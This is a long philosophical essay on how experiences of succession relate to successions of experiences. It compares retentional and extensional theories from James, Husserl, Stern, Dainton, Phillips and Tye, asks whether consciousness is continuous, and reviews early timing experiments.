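In *The Puzzle of Temporal Experience* (2005), the philosopher Sean Kelly asks how we can experience continuous, dynamic events if we start with what seems to be a sequence of independent, static snapshots. Retentional theorists reply that the content of these experiences was never static. Yet each experience presents a fixed arrangement, such as the note *do* as just past and *re* as present, whereas the notes seem to the listener to go by.

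Husserl can say that do recedes, because the listener's experience when mi sounds presents do as further back than her previous experience did. But this change happens between two experiences, so James's sentence applies to them too. An experience of do as just past, followed by an experience of do as further past, is not in itself an experience of do receding. If the listener needs another awareness to take in this second succession, she may need yet another to take in the succession that awareness belongs to.

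Husserl's solution was the retention of retentions, which makes consciousness aware of its own course as well as of the notes. He called this underlying course the absolute flow, and insisted that its appearance to itself "does not require a second flow". He denied that the phases of the flow can be called simultaneous or successive, and admitted that some of these claims might seem shocking or even absurd. Hoerl thinks we can make sense of them if the nature of an experience at one time depends on experiences at other times. But he doubts that Husserl gives good grounds for preferring this view to an extensional one, and suspects that Husserl's real motive was his idealism about time.

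A defender of the account can answer more simply that if an experience has the content that do gives way to re, then the listener experiences a change, and nothing in the vehicle has to change as well. Asking for more may again confuse the vehicle with the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes people who think that we experience change, succession and persistence from those who, like Bergson and Dainton, also find a directed flow in experience. The simpler answer will satisfy only the first group.

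It also leaves open how we experience longer stretches of music, since a single experience covers only a short part of a song, yet the song seems to continue without a break. Wiese (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Phenomenology of Time Consciousness*, adds a hierarchy to Grush's model to explain why our experience seems continuous and lasting. The extension draws on Stefan Kiebel and colleagues' computational model of how the brain represents sequences. Such a hierarchy might explain why the parts of a song seem connected, but those who think that a fixed content cannot seem to move can raise the question of flow again at every level.

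### Must the listener have heard the first note?

The vehicle and content version of the retentional account allows an experience of succession without a succession of experiences, the reverse of what James's sentence allows. In the table above, a fault could put *do* in the column for the note just past when no *do* had sounded. If the listener's experience consisted in such a row, she would hear *re* as following *do* although she had never heard *do*. James's newly created man, who feels in his first instant that he has already existed for a while, is another case of this kind.

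Husserl rules this out because he requires an impression to precede every retention. The man might be in a state he could not tell apart from retention, but he would retain nothing. Grush's estimates and Lee's traces do not require an earlier experience. The trace of the note *do* ordinarily exists because the note reached the ear, but the brain could have processed it unconsciously.

The singer's voice might wake a woman who becomes conscious only as re begins. Her sleeping brain has registered do, and a trace of it survives. If an experience depends only on the integrated trace, the first experience of her day could be one of re following do. If Husserl is right, she could not yet hear a succession, because she had no experience of do to retain. Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, because she might say that she heard both notes whether she had heard do in her sleep or had only woken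 with a trace of it.

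## The view that experiences of succession are themselves spread over time

According to extensional accounts, an experience of succession consists of successive experiences and lasts about as long as the succession itself. On this view, hearing *re* follow *do* includes hearing *do*, so the woman who wakes just as *re* begins cannot hear this, whatever trace of *do* her sleeping brain has kept. Defenders of these accounts accept James's qualified claim, so they have to explain why hearing *do* and then *re* can make up an experience of succession when hearing a robin in the morning and a nightingale in the evening does not.

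### Stern's "dogma"

David Hume may have held a view of this kind. He wrote in 1739 that five notes on a flute give us the idea of time, although time is not a sixth impression alongside the notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorne Falkenstein takes him to mean that an idea of time represents time by taking time itself, and Adrian Bardon thinks Hume's discussion should count as the classic statement of the extensional account.

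The first explicit defence of this view probably came from Stern, in *Psychische Präsenzzeit* ("Mental Presence-Time", 1897). He held that mental events spread over a short stretch of time can form a single act of consciousness, and he called the stretch that such an act can cover its presence-time. He rejected as a dogma many psychologists' assumption that contents can form one whole in consciousness only if they are all there at the same time. On that assumption, a slice through someone's mental life at an instant would have to contain everything that belongs together. Stern compared the slice to a specimen on a microscope slide, where a single point may give no hint of the continuous structure it came from.

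Stern used the example of the German words *rot* (red), *Ort* (place) and *Tor* (gate), which contain the same three letters in different orders. If a listener grasps *rot* because *r*, *o* and *t* are all in her mind at one moment, he asked, how does she tell it from the other two words? One possible answer is that the sounds fuse into a momentary product whose quality depends on their order. Stern replied that this still treats the word as three pieces that need assembling, whereas even careful introspection finds only a continuous stretch of sound. His question is a good objection to the view that the three sounds are merely present together, but a retentional theorist can answer that a momentary experience represents the *r* as earlier than the *t*.

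Stern described four notes of a melody in the same way, as a successive unity. On his account, we hear them one after another, and the earlier ones don't linger while we hear the last. Charles Strong thought a unity with successive parts was a contradiction, but Stern answered that this depends on what we mean by unity. He counted contents as a unity if we immediately grasp them as belonging together, or if they jointly produce a single result, such as the recognition of a tune. Neither condition requires the contents to be simultaneous.

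Strong also asked why, if we can be directly conscious of a feeling that ended half a second ago, we cannot be directly conscious of one that ended a week ago. Stern answered that presence-time is limited, which states the limit without explaining it. He thought the limit varied with what we perceive and how we attend to it, and he rejected James's figure of twelve seconds. He thought listeners had grasped series of beats that long only by mentally running through them again in compressed form.

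In a footnote, Stern quoted James's sentence and agreed that an act of consciousness can take time without our being aware of the time it takes. But he thought we could not directly perceive a stretch of time unless the content of consciousness on which the perception rests also took time. On his view, then, a succession of experiences is necessary but not sufficient for an experience of succession. He admitted that he could not prove it was necessary, but said this was immediately evident. Retentional theorists deny that it is necessary because they think a brief state can represent a longer time, so the extensional account needs an argument that it is.

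### Specious presents that share parts

Stern put presence-times at a few seconds or less, and he did not explain how such short acts join up into an experience of something that lasts for hours, such as a concert. Russell (1915), in *On the Experience of Time*, proposed that neighbouring specious presents share parts.

Suppose that a drummer taps three times, half a second apart, and that a specious present lasts 0.8 seconds. Call the taps A, B and C, and start the clock at A. The specious present from 0 to 0.8 seconds includes the hearing of A and the hearing of B, so the listener hears B follow A. The specious present from 0.4 to 1.2 seconds includes the hearing of B and the hearing of C, so she hears C follow B. The two specious presents overlap, and the same hearing of B, at 0.5 seconds, is part of both, so she hears B only once.

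A shares a specious present with B, and B with C, but A and C are a full second apart, so no specious present includes both. When C sounds, Russell says, the listener remembers A. Sharing a present is therefore not a transitive relation. If it were, everything the listener had seen and heard since she woke up would fall within one present.

Experiences at different times can share parts only if each lasts for some time. In the theory Broad gave in *Scientific Thought*, each act of awareness is momentary but takes in a short stretch of time. If that stretch is 0.8 seconds, every act between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds takes in tap B. These acts have no parts in common, so each is a separate awareness of B. The philosopher J. D. Mabbott objected in 1951 that we find no such repetition in experience, and that it would make listening to music "a matter of the greatest complexity and difficulty".

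Tye defends the view that we hear the same sound more than once. He argues that hearing a tap at two times is not the same as hearing it as happening at two times. To hear two taps, the listener would need to experience a gap between them, and none of her experiences includes one. Phillips replies that Tye's defense works only if people can be systematically wrong about how many experiences they have had. So whether the repetition is a serious problem depends on how far our experiences can differ from how they seem to us.

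John Foster defended the overlap theory as a way to avoid the same repetition. Suppose a listener can take in three notes of a scale together. She then has experiences of *do-re-mi*, *re-mi-fa* and *mi-fa-so*, and *mi* appears in all three. Foster proposed that these experiences overlap to the same extent as the patterns of notes they present. He distinguished an act of awareness from its content, and held that both take time.

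### Co-consciousness and flow

Overlap explains how one specious present joins the next, but not what holds a single specious present together. Foster explained this unity by an act of awareness that covers the whole specious present. Dainton denies that awareness is anything over and above the contents of experience. On his view, an experienced sound, colour or pain is already conscious and needs no separate act of awareness to make it so.

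Dainton begins with experiences that occur together at a single time, as when a pianist sees the keys, feels them and hears the note. He argues that we experience this co-consciousness itself, and claims that the same relation can hold across a short interval, between hearing *do* and hearing *re*. On this view, James's distinction poses no difficulty. The listener experiences succession because the two notes are co-conscious and she hears *do* flowing into *re*.

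Dainton has to add the flow to his account because co-consciousness has no direction. If *do* is co-conscious with *re*, then *re* is co-conscious with *do*, so the relation alone would not distinguish a rising pair of notes from a falling one. He proposes that every content has its own direction, which is as basic to a note as its pitch or loudness. He says that even a steady note seems to renew itself from moment to moment.

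Phillips objects that Dainton is relying here on a fact about how experience itself unfolds in time. If that can explain flow, Phillips sees no reason why the experience of order can't be explained in the same way, by the hearing of *do* coming before the hearing of *re*. Dainton could reply with James's point that having two experiences in order is not enough for experiencing their order. But the two hearings are also co-conscious, and it is not obvious that hearing *re* follow *do* takes more than co-conscious hearings in that order. Those who find a directed flow in their experience will think this account leaves something out.

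Dainton complains that Husserl merely stipulates that retention has the features his theory needs. Zahavi answers that if Dainton may treat co-consciousness as basic, Husserl may treat retention as basic too. Prosser finds co-consciousness "quite mysterious" and is not certain what it would be like for two experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless short-term memory retains the earlier one. Every theory has to treat something as basic, and co-consciousness at a single time is familiar enough to be a reasonable choice, since a pianist experiences sights and sounds together. It is harder to accept that the same relation holds between experiences at different times, because Dainton's evidence for this is introspective and Prosser does not find the same thing when he introspects.

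Oliver Rashbrook, another philosopher of time perception, doubts that co-consciousness is a single relation. It seems to be transitive among simultaneous experiences. If the pianist's hearing is co-conscious with her seeing, and her seeing with her feeling, then her hearing is co-conscious with her feeling. But it is not transitive across time, as the three taps show. Rashbrook argues that if the relation is basic, we can describe only its logical properties, and since these differ between the two cases, there must be two relations. Tim Bayne has noticed the same tension.

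Dainton's side can reply, again from introspection, that we also know what co-consciousness is like because we experience it, and that it feels the same in both cases. A better reply is that one relation can be transitive in a small group but not in a larger one. "Lives within a hundred metres of" is transitive among the residents of a single cottage but not along a street. Similarly, co-consciousness could be one relation with a limited reach in time, connecting all the simultaneous experiences in a person's consciousness but only some of the successive ones. Dainton would still have to leave the limit unexplained, as Stern did.

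Hoerl thinks that an extensional theorist can do without such a relation. He takes the failure of transitivity to be another way of saying that one experience can last only so long, and he thinks the account needs only that limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this with the example of a traffic light that changes from red to green. Someone's awareness of the change has an earlier phase, in which she sees red, and a later phase, in which she sees green. If she does not have these phases together, she has two experiences and not one. Hoerl can reply that they are phases of one experience, but a critic will ask what makes that true.

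Successive experiences may not need to be close in time to make up an experience of succession. Tye, adapting a case of Dainton's, imagines that God freezes a listener and everything around her just as she finishes hearing *re*, and unfreezes them five years later, when *mi* sounds. Tye thinks that she would hear *mi* follow *re*. If he is right, something other than closeness in time must connect the two hearings. Dainton can say that they are co-conscious. The case also fits Tye's view, since he can say that a brain state representing both notes would survive the freeze unchanged.

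### Does experience share the timing of what it presents?

Stern thought it self-evident that perceiving a stretch of time takes time. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) defends a more general claim, which he calls naïve, that when all goes well, a stream of consciousness inherits the temporal structure of the events it presents. If one sound follows another, so do the experiences of them, and if one sound lasts twice as long as another, so does the experience of it. In an illusion, experience has the temporal structure that the events appear to have.

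In earlier work, Phillips argues for the extensional view from the same two premises as in his reply about the long note. Here his target is the theory that we experience successions at an instant. The first premise is that when we reflect on the timing of an experience, we can go only by the apparent timing of what we experience. The second is that experience cannot systematically differ from how it seems on careful reflection. By the first premise, someone who hears E follow C will judge that her experience of E came after her experience of C. Careful reflection will therefore always lead us to judge that an experience of succession is itself successive. By the second premise, that judgement cannot always be wrong, so our experiences of succession cannot all be momentary.

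Phillips points out that the argument doesn't require people always to be right about their experiences. The theory he is attacking is supposed to cover every experience of succession, so it is false if even some of those experiences are as they seem. But showing that some are as they seem doesn't establish the naïve view, which says that experience always shares every temporal property it presents. Critics have used temporal illusions against this view, and Phillips has tried to reconcile it with several of them.

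Some who agree with Tye that introspection reveals only the objects of experience object to Phillips that it therefore cannot tell us anything about the timing of our experiences. Phillips replies that time is a special case. An experience of something red or square need not be red or square, but our experience is "manifestly in time". This seems right for longer experiences, since someone listening to a symphony knows that her listening has gone on for a while. It is less clear that reflection tells her anything about the timing of an experience that lasts a fraction of a second, and *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* suggests that it might not.

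Rashbrook also relies on the idea that experience is as it seems. He distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the slogan that a succession of appearances does not amount to an experience of succession, and argues that the strong one needs an additional assumption. Anyone who makes that assumption must either deny that experience is as it seems or describe temporal experience in a way that does not fit what it is like. He concludes that only the weak reading is plausible and that an appearance of succession requires a succession of appearances. This adds an argument for Stern's position, but it will not persuade someone who already thinks that experience can mislead us about its own timing.

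Michael Pelczar argues in *Must an Appearance of Succession Involve a Succession of Appearances?* that it does not have to. He starts from the fact that an appearance need not share the features of what appears. There can be an appearance of something round and blue when nothing round or blue exists, and a dream lasting a few minutes can present an hour-long walk.

Stern had reported a dream of this sort. One morning the postman's bell half woke him, and he dreamed that the maid knocked, he called her in, and he opened a long letter and read it to the end. Then the maid really knocked. He guessed that about twenty seconds had passed since the bell, though the events of the dream would have taken at least two minutes. He thought that the mind can compress a long course of events into a short one. While singing one bar of music, he would often have the next bars in mind, in the right order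 and proportions but much faster.

If Stern is right about compression, his dream shows that an experience can be shorter than the events it presents. It doesn't show that an experience of succession can lack successive parts, because the parts of his dream still came one after another. Phillips could also deny that Stern dreamed every line of the letter. Stern may only have dreamed that he had finished it, much as a novelist can write that ten years passed without describing them.

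The way the brain tracks time gives some support to the extensional account, at least for short intervals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares some mechanisms for timing intervals of less than a second to ripples on a lake, whose pattern shows how long ago a pebble dropped. The spreading process itself carries the information, so no separate clock measures the interval. Gerardo Viera suggests that experiences produced in this way take time just as their objects do. But in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint*, he argues against a general extensional account, partly because people sometimes misjudge the order of events they perceive through different senses. This evidence counts against extensional theories that require a strict match between experiences and their objects in every case, but it is compatible with those that allow exceptions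 over very short times.

### Stretches before instants

Phillips and the philosopher Matthew Soteriou hold that longer stretches of experience are more basic than the shorter ones within them. Extensional theorists could instead hold that short experiences are basic and make up longer ones, but Phillips says the thesis that "significant stretches, not instants" are basic defines the extensional view. On his account, what a listener experiences at an instant depends on the longer stretch it falls within, just as whether someone is waltzing at an instant depends on what she does over a longer time. *Experience and time* traces several puzzles to the mistaken idea that experience divides into ever shorter parts of the same kind, down to an instant, as a puddle divides into smaller amounts of water.

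Soteriou's argument starts from the claim that perceptual experience is a process. Listening to a concert unfolds over time, whereas believing that it starts at eight is a state and does not. He draws on Brian O'Shaughnessy, who held that experience constantly renews itself, so that something new is happening in the mind even of someone who stares at a blank wall. A perceiver is also in various states while the process goes on, but Soteriou thinks that she is in them because of the process. To know what perceptual state she is in at noon, we have to know what state she is in over a period that includes noon. He also maintains that thoughts do not unfold as perceptions do, and concludes that theories that model perception on thought-like representation face a problem.

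On this thesis, the two-note experience comes first and the hearing of *do* is only a phase of it, so no relation is needed to join independent pieces into a specious present. One may still ask why experience comes in stretches of about this length. Chuard's worry also applies, because what the listener experiences now partly depends on a whole that is not yet complete. On this view, that dependence is no stranger than someone's first step already being part of a waltz, and it extends only to the end of a short stretch.

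Presentism, the view that only the present moment is real, raises a further difficulty. If it is true, the hearing of *do* no longer exists when *re* sounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it therefore cannot be part of a current experience, just as a non-existent brick cannot help hold up a wall. Momentary experiences avoid this problem. But presentists also have to explain how there can be football matches and waltzes, whose parts never all exist at once, and the same explanation might work for experiences.

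### Where the deeper disagreement lies

Lee complains that the usual definition of the extensional account, that our episodes of experiencing take time, doesn't pick out a distinctive view. He accepts that claim too, because he thinks every experience has the same timing as the physical process it rests on, and that process takes time. Phillips answers that Dainton's definition includes a further claim, that experiences can take in change because they take time. Lee, by contrast, thinks that what an experience presents depends only on its content, not on its length or the order of its phases.

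Phillips thinks the real division is between philosophers who hold that we can be aware of succession only because our experience itself unfolds and those who hold that its unfolding explains nothing. This puts Husserl, the most influential retentional theorist, on the same side as Dainton, a leading critic of retention. Husserl thought that nobody can retain a note without having experienced it, and that the momentary phases of consciousness are abstractions from a continuous flow. O'Shaughnessy belongs with them, since he held that present experience must depend on past experience.

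| Theorist | Must the listener have experienced *do* to hear *re* follow it? | Is she still aware of *do* while *re* sounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Husserl | Yes | Yes, as just past |
| Foster and Dainton | Yes | No, but that awareness is part of the same experience |
| Tye, Grush and Lee | No | Yes, as earlier than *re* |

Phillips groups the theories by whether the listener must have experienced *do*. The older grouping, which puts Husserl with Tye, Grush and Lee, depends on whether she is still aware of it. Phillips thinks the older contrast matters less than it seems to, because Dainton's view involves memory as well. He borrows an example from the British philosopher G. F. Stout, who described hearing a postman's double knock. The listener doesn't recall the first knock when she hears the second, but the second sounds different because she heard the first. Phillips counts this as a basic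 form of memory, since it preserves an earlier awareness, and suggests that co-consciousness does the same.

Stern and Hoerl still differ from Husserl on whether hearing a succession involves awareness of anything as past. Stern said that the present contains an earlier and a later but nothing past, just as the space in front of us contains a left and a right but nothing absent. Hoerl similarly denies that someone who hears a whizz and then a bang first hears the whizz as present and then hears it as past. She hears each in turn, and that is how she is aware of their order. Husserl thought that she must be aware of the whizz as just past. All three hold that hearing the bang follow the whizz depends on having heard the whizz.

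Phillips, who holds the extensional view, asks why time should be special. An experience of a large room doesn't have to be large, so it needs explaining why an experience of one sound following another should have to contain one thing following another. He and Soteriou point out that we are aware of our experiences as happening in time, but not as taking up space, and that we seem unable to separate when we perceive something from when it seems to happen. This may explain why the extensional account seems so natural, but Tye, Grush and Lee can accept these points and still say that the brain could present the same succession more quickly.

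## What the distinction implies about whether consciousness is continuous or discrete

Consciousness could be discrete even if James is right that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. Each experience in a series of separate ones could itself present a succession, so a mind whose experiences came one by one could still hear *re* follow *do*. The fact that we hear *re* follow *do* therefore does not show that consciousness is continuous.

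"Is consciousness continuous?" can mean several things. We may be asking whether a single experience can present one thing as following another. We may be asking how a person's experiences are arranged in time, including whether there are gaps between them when she experiences nothing, and whether they come in smallest units that have no shorter experiences as parts. Such units could follow one another without gaps. Or we may be asking whether her consciousness seems continuous to her. An answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others.

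| Arrangement of experiences | Does any one experience present a succession? | Are there gaps or smallest units? | Does it seem continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instantaneous snapshot at every moment | No | No gaps | She notices no break, but no experience presents the moments as joined |
| Brief snapshots with tiny gaps (Chuard) | No | Both | Yes, according to Chuard |
| Separate atoms that present overlapping stretches of time | Yes | Both | Yes |
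| Separate atoms that present stretches laid end to end | Yes | Both | Only within each stretch |
| Extended experiences that share parts (Foster and Dainton) | Yes | No gaps | Yes |
| One experience for each waking day (Tye) | Yes | Gaps only in sleep | Yes |

When atoms of experience present overlapping stretches of time, gaps between the atoms need not leave gaps in what they present. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener has an experience lasting 0.05 seconds, then experiences nothing for 0.05 seconds, and so on through a song. She is conscious only half the time, but each experience presents the 0.3 seconds of music before it began. The experience that begins 0.3 seconds into the song presents everything from the start to 0.3 seconds, and the next presents 0.1 to 0.4. Every moment of the song falls within what some experience presents, so she hears all of it as an unbroken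 course of sound.

If the stretches lay end to end, one atom might present *do* followed by *re*, and the next *mi* followed by *fa*. The listener would hear two successions, but no experience would present *mi* as following *re*. She would have to work that out from memory, as she does with the movement of a clock's hour hand.

In the table's first row, the series has no gaps, but nobody in that condition has an experience of succession. Dainton's reply to the theorist who posits infinitely many snapshots is James's point applied to a denser series. Given James's distinction, the fact that someone's experiences come very close together does not by itself show that she experiences a continuous course of events. Closeness could still sometimes be enough. Phillips's simple-minded account holds that it is enough when the experiences are near enough in time, but that further claim needs its own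 defence. James's distinction also does not settle whether the series has gaps, since a listener can have experiences of succession in a series with gaps and in one without.

### What James meant by "continuous"

In his chapter on the stream of thought, James defined "continuous" as "that which is without breach, crack, or division". The thesis he defended there is weaker than this definition suggests, because it allows for gaps in time. He claimed that each person's thought is *sensibly* continuous, by which he meant two things. First, consciousness after a gap feels as if it belongs with the consciousness before it, as part of the same self. Second, changes in the quality of consciousness from one moment to the next are never absolutely abrupt.

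James thought gaps in consciousness might be more common than people suppose. Someone under nitrous oxide, or in a faint or an epileptic seizure, may lose consciousness without knowing it, and the "broken edges" of her conscious life then meet over the gap. James compared this to the blind spot, the patch of each eye that does not respond to light. We see no hole because what we see on either side seems to join up. He wrote that expecting consciousness to feel such an interruption would be like expecting the eye to feel a gap of silence because it cannot hear.

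Sleep is different, because on waking we usually know that we have been asleep, and often roughly for how long. James thought that we infer this from signs. When Peter and Paul wake in the same bed, each connects at once with his own past and never with the other's. Peter may know what Paul was thinking as he dozed off, but he remembers his own last thoughts with a "warmth and intimacy" that this knowledge lacks. In this sense his consciousness is continuous, although it stopped for eight hours.

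This continuity means that the experiences belong to the same person, and it has little to do with experiencing succession. If Peter heard an owl just before he fell asleep and a cockerel just after he woke, both experiences are his, but he did not hear the cockerel follow the owl.

James raises an objection to his second claim himself. A clap of thunder seems to cut the stream in two. He replies that this confuses thoughts with the things they are about. The thunder ends the silence, but someone who hears the thunder is still aware of the silence that came before. He says we hear "thunder-breaking-upon-silence-and-contrasting-with-it", and that the transition is no more a break in the thought than a joint is a break in a stick of bamboo.

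James's reply is good, and it anticipates the later distinction between vehicle and content, but it shows only that the content of the later state includes the silence before it. A separate state could have that content too. If the listener had been unconscious for a twentieth of a second before the thunder, her experience of it could still present the silence as just past. To show that consciousness has no breaks, James needs his other argument, about the brain. He says that a brain state never dies away instantly and that changes in the brain are never absolutely discontinuous, so the states of mind that depend on them must also shade into each other.

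Continuous change in the brain implies continuous consciousness only if every gradual change in the brain brings a gradual change in the mind. Someone can press a light switch with steadily increasing force, and the light still comes on all at once. If consciousness depends on brain activity passing some threshold, then a smoothly changing brain could produce a consciousness that starts and stops.

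### From a measuring tape to drops

In his chapter on time, James said that the moments we count off are discrete only because our acts of noticing are. He borrowed an image from Shadworth Hodgson, in which sensation is like a measuring tape and perception is like the machine that stamps the marks on it. We take in a steady sound as "the same! the same! the same!", but the divisions belong to our recognising it, and the sound itself is continuous.

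James later used nearly the same observation to support a different conclusion. In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), lectures much influenced by Bergson, he says that what we perceive changes in "discrete pulses", and that at each pulse we say "more" or "less". He says that both experience and time itself come to us in drops.

James's main reason comes from the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno. Before twenty seconds can pass, half of them must pass, then half of what remains, and so on. However many of these steps are completed, some time is always left, so James argues that if time were endlessly divisible, the twenty seconds would never end. A bottle, by contrast, empties in a finite number of drops, because either a whole drop comes out or nothing does. If time also grew by units of a definite size, the paradox would disappear.

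James knew the standard answer, that the steps get shorter in proportion and take only twenty seconds altogether, but he thought it missed the point because there is still no last step. The lack of a last step does not imply that the process never ends, however. Each step is over by the twentieth second, and no part of the twenty seconds lies outside all the steps. The argument is also not specific to consciousness, since it would apply equally to a falling stone.

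His evidence about experience itself is the threshold, a term he takes from the German psychologist Gustav Fechner for the least change we can detect. As a sound swells, we notice it getting louder by definite increments. But his 1890 view can explain this without drops, because the sensation may grow smoothly while we notice the change in steps. Thresholds therefore don't decide between his earlier view and his later one.

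The later view is also less of a reversal than the word "drops" suggests. In the next lecture, James says that even our smallest feelings have earlier and later parts, and that we feel the one run on into the other. We can divide a drop in thought, but nobody ever feels one half without the other. He adds that "all real units of experience overlap." He pictures a ruler sliding along a row of dots, long enough to cover at least three of them. As one dot leaves at one end, others come in at the other, so there are always dots under the ruler. He also describes men carrying a log, some letting go while others take hold, so that the log never falls.

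So for the later James, experience comes in smallest units, or "drops". Each drop presents a succession, and there are no gaps between drops. In both 1890 and 1909 he rejected the view that experience is made of separate units, like beads on a string, but he changed his mind about whether the stream of consciousness has smallest units at all.

### Not noticing a gap

James's remark about the blind spot contains an argument that applies to gaps in experience of any length. During a gap, a person has no experience that could register it. The experience before the gap is already over, and the one after can register it only if its content includes a pause, as when she hears a note, a silence and another note. If she hears the later note as following directly after the earlier one, she will never know that anything was missing.

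A series of experiences with unfelt gaps would not necessarily seem continuous. Not experiencing a gap is different from experiencing that there is none, just as not seeing a spider in a room is different from seeing that the room has no spiders. Hoerl credits this distinction to Oliver Rashbrook, who separates the claim that consciousness appears to be continuous from the claim that it does not appear to be discontinuous. The second, weaker claim is true of someone who watches an hour hand, since she notices no breaks in her experience, although she never sees the hand move.

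The distinction between not experiencing a gap and experiencing the absence of one resembles James's own. A succession of experiences with no felt break between them differs from an experience of something continuing without a break. A listener who hears a violinist hold a note has the second kind of experience, because she hears the note continue and doesn't merely fail to hear it stop.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the snapshot account agree that ordinary consciousness seems deeply continuous. They can easily explain why we never notice gaps between snapshots, since no snapshot presents a pause. They have a harder time explaining why a held note seems to continue, since no snapshot presents it as continuing. Chuard tries to explain that impression by appealing to memory and gradual transitions.

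Rashbrook, writing later as Oliver Rashbrook-Cooper, argues in *The stream of consciousness* that identifying the stream-like character of consciousness with the absence of gaps raises the worry that the stream might be an illusion. If consciousness is like a stream because it has no gaps, then discovering brief gaps would show that there is no stream. He distinguishes the flow of experience from its continuity and explains both by an extensional account. Separating the stream-like character from the absence of gaps has an advantage even if one does not accept that account. The listener's impression that the violin note goes on is an impression of the note, so if the note did go on, she was right about it, whether or not there were brief gaps in her hearing.

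### What introspection can tell us

Galen Strawson argues from his experience of his own consciousness that it consists of pulses separated by momentary states of complete unconsciousness. According to *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness*, he thinks the apparent flow is an illusion. On his view, we notice that successive pulses have continuous contents and mistake this for continuity in the process of consciousness.

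The diagnosis of the mistake is plausible, and it would apply equally to my invented listener's atoms. Strawson's evidence is weaker, because if James is right about unfelt gaps, nobody can observe a moment of her own complete unconsciousness. Strawson may have noticed that his thoughts keep starting afresh, but a thought can do that without a gap in consciousness before it. James, looking at the same sort of thing in himself, compared the transitions between thoughts to the joints in bamboo, which are not breaks in the wood.

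Training may affect whether people find their experience continuous or discrete. *Lecture Two*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes meditation training that directs attention to discontinuity and lets experienced practitioners notice it. It concludes that waking experience gives no hard evidence of a continuous flow, because what people find depends on what they look for and what they look away from. If so, the meditators' reports are not hard evidence of discontinuity either. Training may have taught them to detect breaks that were always there, or it may have changed their experiences or how they describe them.

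Andrew Y. Lee (not the Geoff Lee who defends the retentional account) gives a more general reason to doubt that introspection can settle the matter. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, he considers what he calls smooth experiences, whose character changes perfectly gradually, such as seeing a blue sky or hearing a rising pitch. He develops a model on which these experiences are discrete, and argues that introspection leaves both possibilities open, although it seems to favour the view that they are continuous.

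A synthesiser can raise a pitch in steps too small for anyone to hear, and the result sounds like a smooth slide. Those steps are in the sound, but if the listener's experience also changed in very small steps, she might be no better at detecting those. Introspection, like hearing, has limited resolution, so we should expect experience to seem smooth whenever its steps fall below that limit.

Some psychologists hope that experiments can better settle whether consciousness is continuous or discrete. A few have taken our judgements about quick flashes of light as evidence for discrete "perceptual frames", which *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* estimates last about a tenth of a second.

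### One experience a day

If we cannot find boundaries between our experiences, perhaps there are none. Michael Tye gives a similar argument for what he calls the one-experience view, on which a single experience begins when someone wakes from dreamless sleep and ends only when she next loses consciousness.

As Hoerl sets out the argument, Tye starts by claiming that through introspection we are aware of flashes and notes but not of our experiences of them. He then asks when an ordinary visual experience began and when it will end. Because we can't answer this by introspection, he takes the simplest hypothesis to be that a person has a single experience, which represents everything she experiences while she is awake.

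Tim Bayne and Dainton draw a different conclusion from the same difficulty. They say that if nothing in introspection favours one way of dividing up the day, it is more natural to conclude that many ways are legitimate and none is the right one. Mabbott had suggested something similar in 1951. This seems to me at least as reasonable as Tye's conclusion, since a lack of obvious divisions in the day does not show that it contains only one experience.

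If there is no right way to count experiences, there may be no definite answer to whether consciousness is discrete in the sense that experiences have smallest units. We could still ask whether consciousness has gaps, because whether someone was conscious at a given moment does not depend on how we count experiences.

Hoerl thinks that Bayne and Dainton concede too much. On his individuation argument, the contrast between the clock hands marks how long a single experience can last. We can discover that limit by introspection without observing our experiences themselves, because we do so by noticing which movements we can see. He also separates two of Tye's claims, that a whole waking day is a single experience and that experiences never have shorter experiences as parts. His argument counts only against the first. An extensional theorist will reject both claims, but a retentional theorist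 could reject the first and keep the second.

Hoerl's larger complaint is that Tye uses one notion of unity to explain both how someone hears *re* follow *do* and what unifies her consciousness over a day. If the individuation argument is right, she has many separate experiences in a day, and her stream of consciousness is unified in a different sense, which is that she notices no discontinuity between one experience and the next. Hoerl finds traces of the same confusion in Dainton, who explains the unity of the whole stream by chains of the relation that is supposed to make each experience of succession possible.

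Two of Tye's own cases raise a problem for his view. He counts two experiences for the man who sleeps between *re* and *mi*. But he must count only one for the listener whom God freezes for five years between the same notes, since he thinks that she hears *mi* follow *re*. Nothing happens in a frozen brain, so by any ordinary standard she was unconscious throughout, and on his view unconsciousness ends an experience. Tye could say that the freeze suspended her experience without ending it, just as a cricket match suspended overnight is still one match. He would then need to explain why sleep doesn't merely suspend the man's experience too.

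The most likely explanation is that the sleeper's brain keeps working and loses its trace of *re*, at least in the form needed to hear a succession, whereas the frozen brain keeps everything as it was. If so, hearing the succession depends on whether the effects of the first note survive, and the length of the interruption matters only because those effects usually fade. Someone watching an hour hand stays conscious throughout and still misses the transition. An interruption of consciousness therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for missing a succession.

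The freeze is a thought experiment, and we are confident about what the listener would hear because we assume that a brain restored to exactly its earlier state would carry on as if nothing had happened. That assumption is much easier to accept when the interruption lasts only a few hundredths of a second. If experiments showed that waking consciousness has gaps that short, and that traces of what we have just heard outlast them, we would have no reason to conclude that we never hear one note follow another.

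## Experiments on the timing of perception

Since introspection cannot reveal very brief gaps in consciousness, psychologists present events in quick succession and ask people how many there were, which came first, or how they looked. The experimenters know to the millisecond when each event happened and what people answered, but they have to infer when the experiences in between took place. Most disputes about these experiments concern that inference.

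### Noticing two events and telling their order

James asked what the shortest time is that we can distinctly feel, and took his answer from the Austrian physiologist Sigmund Exner. Exner could hear two clicks as separate when they were only about 0.002 seconds apart. He needed at least 0.044 seconds to recognise two sparks, side by side at the centre of his view, as successive. With one sound at each ear he needed 0.064 seconds, about thirty times as long as for the clicks. He needed 0.16 seconds when a sight came before a sound, but only 0.06 when the sound came first.

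These figures vary by a factor of eighty in one man. If consciousness had a shortest moment within which everything seems simultaneous, they should have clustered around its length. James also quotes the psychologist G. Stanley Hall, who found that three or four clicks must be farther apart than two for a listener to hear them as separate. At shorter intervals, listeners often confidently counted three or four clicks as two or three.

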